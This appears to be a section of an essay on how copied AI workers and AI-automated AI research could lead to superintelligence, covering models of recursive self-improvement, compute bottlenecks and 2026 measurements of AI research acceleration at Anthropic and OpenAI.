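Counting only hours worked, the copies from a single training run could already meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to outdo, within one year, tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Fifty thousand people working 2,000 hours a year put in a billion hours over ten years. The 1.56 million workers in the calculation would put in 12.5 million hours a day and reach a billion in 80 days. The corrected figure of 390,000 workers would take 320 days.

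Hours of work are a poor measure of what a group of people can achieve, because people's minds differ. A million people picked at random would include somebody with a one-in-a-million talent for mathematics, but copying a median person a million times would produce nobody above the median. Copying an AI system also doesn't fix its weaknesses, because every copy shares them. Developers can give the copies different instructions or train some of them further as specialists, but Genewein and colleagues call the specialisation in today's groups of agents "often superficial" and say the gains often come from working in parallel.

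Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If *n* copies each estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of their answers is as good as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.25, ten copies are as good as about three independent estimates, and a million copies are as good as about four. Adding copies can't correct a misconception they all learned in training. People share misconceptions too, but they have had different teachers and lives, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of copies.

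Large groups also have to coordinate. A group of 64 workers contains 2,016 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 390,000 contains about 76 billion. Human organisations coordinate through layers of managers, and information gets lost at every layer. Genewein and colleagues think AI could manage with far fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in a fairly literal sense talk to every employee. If each of 390,000 copies sent in a 100-token report every day, a day's reports would fill about 290 books of 100,000 words. A model reading one book a second would finish them in about five minutes, although it would probably have to read them in batches and rely on its own notes.

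Sotala adds that copies could cooperate without selfishness. In a large human group, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's effort hardly changes the result. Copies with the same goal, and no particular interest in their own survival, would not be tempted in this way. But copies that share a goal can still get confused. In the Bun port, for example, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work. An attacker who finds an argument that misleads one copy can also probably use it to mislead them all.

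The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support copying for some kinds of work. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent studies of scaling groups of agents examine a trade-off between finishing sooner and using more tokens in total, and the result depends on how easily the task divides and how the group is organised. The Bun port divided very well, file by file, but research mathematics is harder to divide. In the First Proof trial, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at about 52 times the cost.

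The philosopher James Bach, whom Sotala cites, argued that corporations, governments and universities are already more powerful than any individual, so AI would increase their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that an organisation can hire more people but can't make them think faster or redesign their minds, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows. He is right about people, but today's AI shares some of these problems, and nobody yet knows how efficiency changes as the number of AI copies grows from 64 to a million.

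A million copies of a human-level system would probably outdo any human organisation at work that divides into parts and is easy to check. Their numbers would help much less on a problem that needs one idea none of them is likely to have. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, so this claim seems too strong unless the copies differ from one another more than they do now. But even without meeting that definition, the copies could give a developer more skilled labour than most countries have.

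### What brains still do better

Brains use very little energy. If the data centre in the copying calculation draws 100 megawatts and does the work of 390,000 people, it uses about 256 watts per worker. That is nearly 13 times as much as a brain uses and about two and a half times as much as a whole human body at rest. The comparison changes if it includes education. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours by the age of 20. Training for 100 days at 100 megawatts uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 68,000 brains use by that age, but only about 615 kilowatt-hours per copy when divided among 390,000 copies.

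People also learn from much less material than AI models do. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute for ten hours a day would hear about 700 million words in 20 years. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 16,000 times as many words. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because they also learn from what they see and do, and evolution gave their brains a head start. Still, learning from few examples helps where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases or a company's third attempt to enter a new market. But once one copy of a model has learned something from a large amount of data, developers can in principle give the result to all the others.

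The ability to do physical work is harder to copy. Karnofsky's human-level AI can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer, which leaves out plumbing, nursing and most repairs. Software that has learned to control a robot can run on every robot of the same model, but somebody has to build each robot, and factories can't double their output quickly. The number of AI workers could therefore grow much faster in office work than in physical work.

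The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggests that the slowness of human communication is an advantage. Because people communicate so slowly, they have had to form compact ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data needs such ideas less and may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give models human ideas ready-made, though they aren't sure this is enough.

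Their co-author Alexander Lerchner has developed this worry into what the group calls the abstraction barrier. The researchers consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People worked out those ideas over centuries by observing the world and testing their guesses. If computation alone can't do this, AI may never go beyond the concepts people have already formed, and may be superhuman only in speed and memory.

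No one has run that experiment on a model of modern size. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the barrier, at least in its strongest form, because one of them used a code that a specialist called completely new. But mathematicians work with symbols that people have already defined, and Lerchner's claim is about forming concepts from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if the barrier kept every individual system near human level, large groups of fast copies could still far exceed that level. For example, several hundred million Isaac Newtons who could run experiments would have achieved far more in 1687 than he did alone, even without general relativity.

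### How far away the physical limits are

Physics limits every mind. Signals can't travel faster than light, a given space can hold only so much information, and erasing information always releases some heat. Mathematics also sets limits, since some problems have no general solution and others may take impossibly long to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues observe that it is hard to work out from such limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

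The laws of physics set a rough upper limit on computation. Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do at most 10^40 operations a second if it consisted of ordinary matter. With exotic matter that explodes during the calculation, the limit rises to 10^50. Estimates of what a human-level mind needs vary widely, from 10^11 operations a second to 10^25 for a detailed simulation of a whole brain. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter is a million billion times the highest of these estimates.

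Lloyd's figure is an upper limit, and heat would stop any ordinary computer long before it got there. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased a single bit, the one-litre machine would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power the Earth receives from the sun. Engineers could avoid some of this heat by designing computers that erase fewer bits, but nobody has built a practical one on a large scale.

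The human brain runs on 20 watts, so that much power is enough for human-level thinking. Even if engineers only matched that efficiency, a data centre that drew one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 50 million human-level minds.

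## When AI does the research that improves AI

A developer with enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of human-level AI workers could have them do AI research. If they found a way to run the same model with half the computation, the same chips could run twice as many workers, all of which could look for the next improvement. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of loop, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement. The AI doesn't have to rewrite itself, and people may still do much of the work.

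One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. AI systems propose ideas for improving AI, write the code and test the ideas in experiments.
2. Some of the ideas work, and they make AI cheaper to train, cheaper to run or more capable.
3. The developer combines these ideas in a new system and checks that it works.
4. The new system takes over the research, so the same chips now do more of it or do it better.

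Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI could be different. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A faster computer speeds up only part of a chip designer's job, because people do the rest at the same pace as before. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

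### Software, chips and factories

AI can improve the software that runs on existing chips, design better chips, or help people make and power more of them. Chan and colleagues focus on software because that feedback loop is the fastest. A developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that usually take years. A company could also run the software loop entirely in its existing data centres.

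Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement in another way, by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the AI's design, meaning its code or hardware. "Memetic" improvement, like human culture, adds to a stock of tools, proofs, notes and training data that later systems can use. AlphaZero got better at Go this way, by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. "Cooperative" improvement comes from dividing up the work, which frees resources that can support more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt and farm for his food, even if he had owned every earlier physics book.

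People became more capable in recent history mainly through culture and cooperation, because genes change slowly. Developers can change an AI's design quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people. They also think AI may already be improving through data, since developers now train new models partly on material produced by earlier ones. They are unsure whether cooperation will add much.

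### A model of the software loop

Most attempts to calculate where the software loop leads use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then *S* grows at the proportional rate

*c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

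where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly the good ideas run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

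Progress therefore slows when the number of human researchers is fixed. But if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling *S* doubles the amount of research those chips do, so *R* rises in proportion to *S* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns parameter *r* = λ/β is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *r* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and growth slows.

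If λ − β = 0.1, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. All the doublings together take 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … times as long as the first, and this sum never exceeds about 15. If λ − β = −0.25, each doubling instead takes 19% longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone now halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, the formula gives these times for ten doublings, which multiply *S* by about a thousand:

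| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 12 days | 1.5 years |
| 0.1 | 4.5 months | 2.4 months | 2.8 years |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| −0.25 | 4.5 months | 21 months | 9.2 years |

With λ − β = 0.1, *S* reaches infinity in the formula after about five and a half years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop fitting before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but fails as the process runs into some limit. The formula could still be accurate while software improved many thousandfold. With λ − β = −0.25, *S* never becomes infinite but keeps growing without limit, in the long run in proportion to the fourth power of time.

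Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion". *S* measures how many AI workers the chips can run, and the formula doesn't include any gain in their intelligence. He thinks the result may be a lower bound, because the workers could also spend some of their time making AI more intelligent.

But developers still need efficiency gains. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these gains increase the number of automated researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. If AI became more capable but no cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers would stay fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain even steady exponential progress as ideas get harder to find.

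### Estimates of the returns to research

The most direct estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in a post for Epoch AI called *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted the papers published each year in three fields of AI, as a stand-in for research effort, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, they give a 90% chance that the true value is between 1.07 and 3.21. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the 90% ranges extend well below 1.

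Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4 and λ − β = 0.39. If nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

These calculations need a value for λ as well as for *r*, and the estimate of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If both are half as large as estimated, *r* stays the same but λ − β falls to about 0.2, and progress takes 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. So even if *r* is high enough for growth to accelerate, a smaller gap between λ and β means the acceleration takes longer to notice.

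Papers are also a poor measure of research effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that contributed heavily to residual connections, a technique used in language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency improved about threefold a year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, *r* is about 0.96.

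The data also don't separate the effects of better software from those of computing power, which grew rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent gains from better software may have needed the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which could make *r* higher.

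Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could start an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025) made informed guesses about its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They put the chance at about 60% that it would fit more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. The estimates of *r* in this literature are close enough to 1 that, with a modest error in the data, the true value could be on either side.

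### A reproduction number for improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI progress somewhat like an epidemic. Just as an epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, AI progress amplifies itself if each gain in research ability leads to more than one further gain of the same size. The paper's reproduction number for these gains is χ*a*/σ. The term *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and approval and gets into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

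If AI does all the research and none of the benefit is lost, the reproduction number in Jones's formula is *r*. The fraction χ is useful because it accounts for lost benefit. If half of the potential benefit is lost because human reviewers can't keep up or there are too few chips to test every idea, an *r* of 1.4 becomes an effective 0.7, and the loop no longer amplifies itself.

Burtsev also shows that fast progress isn't evidence of an explosion. A company that doubles its research budget makes faster progress, but the reproduction number stays the same because the company also uses up the easy ideas faster. A loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary acceleration for some time. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much more productive each generation of AI makes the work on the next.

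He illustrates this with five scenarios that all start in 2026 and differ only in the strength of the feedback. He places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. He set the pace so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
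| Reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Well above 1 for a time | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Far above 1 for a time | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev says the dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that current methods can reach superintelligence, so the scenarios can't be evidence that they can. The scenarios do show that feedback affects the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than the date of AGI. In the scenario where the number is slightly above 1 for a time, it falls below 1 again well before AGI arrives, and the gap is still only a sixth as long as it is without feedback.

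### Ideas get harder to find

Research usually becomes less productive as a field matures. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues (2020, cited in Genewein et al.), who estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research goes the same way, each new generation of AI researchers could have to work harder for smaller gains.

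Genewein and colleagues reply that training more human researchers takes years and costs a lot, while a company can multiply its AI researchers much faster and more cheaply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. On a fixed set of chips, with software improving threefold a year, this would take a little over two and a half years.

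That reply shows that the workforce can grow quickly, but not that it grows faster than the problems get harder. Bloom's example is more encouraging on this point than it sounds. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. If chips doubled in performance every two years for four decades, they doubled about 20 times. By this rough calculation, *r* for chips was almost 5, even though each researcher achieved far less than before. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom's figures count spending on equipment as well as people. The returns to extra researchers alone would be lower.

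The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), whom Genewein and colleagues cite, calls it a strong assumption that such accelerating growth will last. He is right that it can't last forever, and Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. But an explosion doesn't have to last long to make progress much faster. At λ − β = 0.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after *S* doubles between eight and nine times, an improvement of about 360-fold. Whether software can still improve that much is unknown, and this matters more than what happens in the distant future.

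### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do research have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work, and those experiments need chips. If AI improves AI through software alone, the number of chips stays fixed, so a million AI researchers sharing them might spend most of their time waiting for a turn.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this bottleneck is. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher. If it is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips, but if it is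 below 1, those chips limit research effort however many researchers there are.

With compute as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the input was instead the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

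The two answers differ because compute became cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. The price of a given amount of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies used far more compute per researcher, which looks like replacing people with chips. But the price of one experiment near the size of the largest model rose even faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they seem to have been paying more for something people can't replace.

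The second answer rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the compute companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they concede the estimate could be badly wrong. They also have only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

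Even so, the problem they describe is real. Better algorithms alone don't solve it, because they make the largest models and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion. Learning from smaller experiments helps up to a point. If researchers can trust an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model, they can run a thousand times as many, but then they face the same limit again. So AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible, since people can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, but nobody has shown how far it can go.

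Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, in which the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research input. Adding AI researchers without adding chips then raises only the remaining third, so *r* falls to a third of its original value. All their central estimates of *r* drop below 1, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop slows down.

If the elasticity is below 1, the important question is how high the ceiling is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example from a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would fit ten years of progress into four months, which most people would call an explosion even though it has a limit. With compute and researchers weighted equally, an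 elasticity of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to twice the present pace, which would be useful but hardly an explosion.

Some improvements also make a big difference only in large models. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), cited by Chan and colleagues, found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it uses little. If many of the best ideas are like this, small experiments will miss them, and past software progress depended more on the growing supply of chips than it seems. Both would make an explosion on fixed hardware less likely. But developers who stopped adding chips would keep the large stock they already have, so they could still find ideas that work at today's scale.

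Ho and Whitfill think more statistics from old papers won't settle these questions. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. They also suggest testing how well improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, although only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

### Waiting for the next model

In Jones's formula, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, somebody has to build the improvement into a new system first, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible.

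In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if computers did the work of doubling their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the computers would then work twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. They would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But this works only if the time each doubling takes can become arbitrarily short. If every doubling takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any year, and growth can never become infinite.

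Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could bring a larger gain than the last. For example, if four successive three-month generations improved software efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the software would be about 33,000 times as efficient after a year. Ord thinks that if there is an explosion at all, we should expect this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

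Training time makes the fastest forecasts harder to believe. When λ − β is 0.39, the tenth doubling takes 12 days. A new model that takes three months to train would have to deliver several such doublings at once, or developers would have to find improvements that don't need a new model. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can repeatedly improve a model they have already trained, and that more efficient training takes less time, but they don't know how far either approach can go.

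In Burtsev's model, if each gain leads to 1.5 further gains and each cycle of improvement takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers there are. If a cycle takes three months, the maximum is about fivefold. Training time therefore limits how fast an explosion could be, but doesn't prevent one.

### The work that AI can't do

All these calculations assume that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can slow the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much. If AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, total research capacity can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone. Here σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

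Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks. If extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another, research capacity can rise at most tenfold, because people can spend all their time on the remaining 10%. If extra work can partly make up for missing work (σ = 0.5), the limit is a hundredfold. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the two limits are a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Progress can therefore keep accelerating as long as AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. No one has good data on which tasks AI will automate last.

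Genewein and colleagues suspect that AI self-improvement could stall or go wrong because nobody has a fast and reliable way to measure general intelligence above the human level. A system that trains its successor on a flawed test will pass on the flaw. Self-improvement may therefore work well for efficiency, mathematics and programming, but poorly for abilities that are hard to check.

### Many laboratories instead of one

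The economist Robin Hanson, in a long-running debate with Yudkowsky, doubts that a single AI would improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements by many organisations, which copy, sell and build on one another's work. Each project relies mostly on improvements made by others, so it is unlikely to pull far ahead.

Burtsev's model suggests that this is a better argument against one dominant AI than against an explosion. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, neither could keep a self-amplifying loop going alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But across both laboratories, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so their combined progress accelerates.

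He also compares closed laboratories that share little with an open group whose members learn a lot from one another. The open group gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years and the closed laboratories in 6.1, even though he assumes the open group puts in 20% less effort. He picked the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the exact times mean little. But even if Hanson is right that no laboratory will get far ahead, AI as a whole could still move well beyond human level very quickly.

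### Passing human level without an explosion

AI could pass human level without an intelligence explosion, because passing it only requires progress to continue, at any speed, after AI gets there. People often treat the two as the same prediction, so they take doubts about one as doubts about the other. An explosion requires *r* to stay above 1 for a while, after allowing for scarce chips, lost improvements and tasks that people still have to do. The evidence doesn't settle whether it will.

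When λ − β = −0.25, the loop fails to take off, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about nine years, with no new chips and no help from people. In reality, companies would probably keep buying chips and human researchers would keep working, so progress would be faster. Difficult ideas, slow training runs and a shortage of compute for experiments are all reasons to expect the doublings to take longer, but not reasons to expect progress to end at the level of the median person.

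However, a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't by itself make AI think better. If the gain only lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of a human-level system, AI will pass human level through numbers and speed, with all the limits that identical copies have. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. To get better thinking, the company has to use the gain to train more capable models, and nobody knows how much more capable a thousandfold gain would make them.

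Whether AI passes human level in quality therefore depends on whether more effective compute and better methods keep producing better minds, not on *r*. If they do, *r* mainly affects how long people have to prepare. In Burtsev's scenarios with feedback, the time from AGI to superintelligence ranges from less than six months to 53 years.

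## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

In Burtsev's scenarios, the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. Public tests can't measure that. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the test fifteen months later. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, such scores don't show how much faster a laboratory works when it uses the model. Only figures from inside the companies can show that, and those published in 2026 measure four different things:

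1. the share of code that AI writes
2. the share of research that AI leads
3. the output of each researcher
4. the rate at which models improve

An intelligence explosion would be a change in the fourth. The first can exceed 90% while the fourth hardly moves.

### Why 95% of the code can mean 9% more progress

Suppose a research project takes a researcher 100 hours, including 25 hours of writing code. AI then starts writing 95% of the code. The researcher now spends 5 hours writing code and an extra 5 checking the AI's work, so the project takes 85 hours and each researcher can complete about 18% more projects in the same time. People still choose every experiment, so AI doesn't lead any of the research.

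The models improve less than 18% faster, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips that run experiments. With the same chips, 18% more labour makes progress about 9% faster.

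Similarly, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### Code and output per researcher

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. One quarter earlier, The Decoder had reported eight times as much and said the real productivity gain was unclear.

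If both figures count code in the same way, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months. Research output probably didn't grow as much, because engineers ask AI for tools and tests that they would never have written themselves, and AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

Staff surveys have a similar problem. A researcher who finishes each task four times as fast may still produce much less than four times the value, if many of the extra tasks weren't worth doing before. One Anthropic survey suggested that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the exact question had been and how long people had spent answering it. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold increase in labour would make software progress about 2.1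 times as fast, even without more chips.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the results gave little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Claude's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 days

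In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure the second quantity directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI's actions and how the company divides its compute. For the first measurement, Anthropic had its own models rate the work. By their ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision.

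A model may rate a closely related model too highly. But if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months, that bias would have inflated the February result too, so the increase is more credible than the level.

The share also depends on the total amount of work. If people lead 100 projects and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the projects, but people do the same work as before. If Claude instead took over 26% of the necessary work and did it almost instantly, people could concentrate on the other 74%. Research capacity could then rise by up to 35%, or more if extra work on one task can make up for missing work on another.

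The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Six months of data are a weak basis for this projection, particularly if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

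OpenAI announced on 6 September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The tenth of researchers who used the most AI each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

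These numbers measure the inputs to research rather than its output, so the 3.1 figure is compatible with both a large and a small speedup. If a day of an agent's work contributed as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour and, by Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If it contributed a tenth as much, progress would be only 16% faster.

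### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

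Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear standard of success, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

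METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The result surprised many people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. So METR doesn't seem to have simply found what it expected.

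Still, the estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods and notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz writes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump rather than a faster trend.

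A new training method can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. These models work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, inside METR's comparison period, so they can't easily explain all of a speed-up that began a year later.

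### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

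The estimates of algorithmic progress would matter most for the question of an intelligence explosion. Without them, outsiders can't use METR's work to tell whether the returns parameter *r* is above 1. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, but the public has to take this largely on trust. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

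Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The redactions therefore don't necessarily hide a weaker case. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

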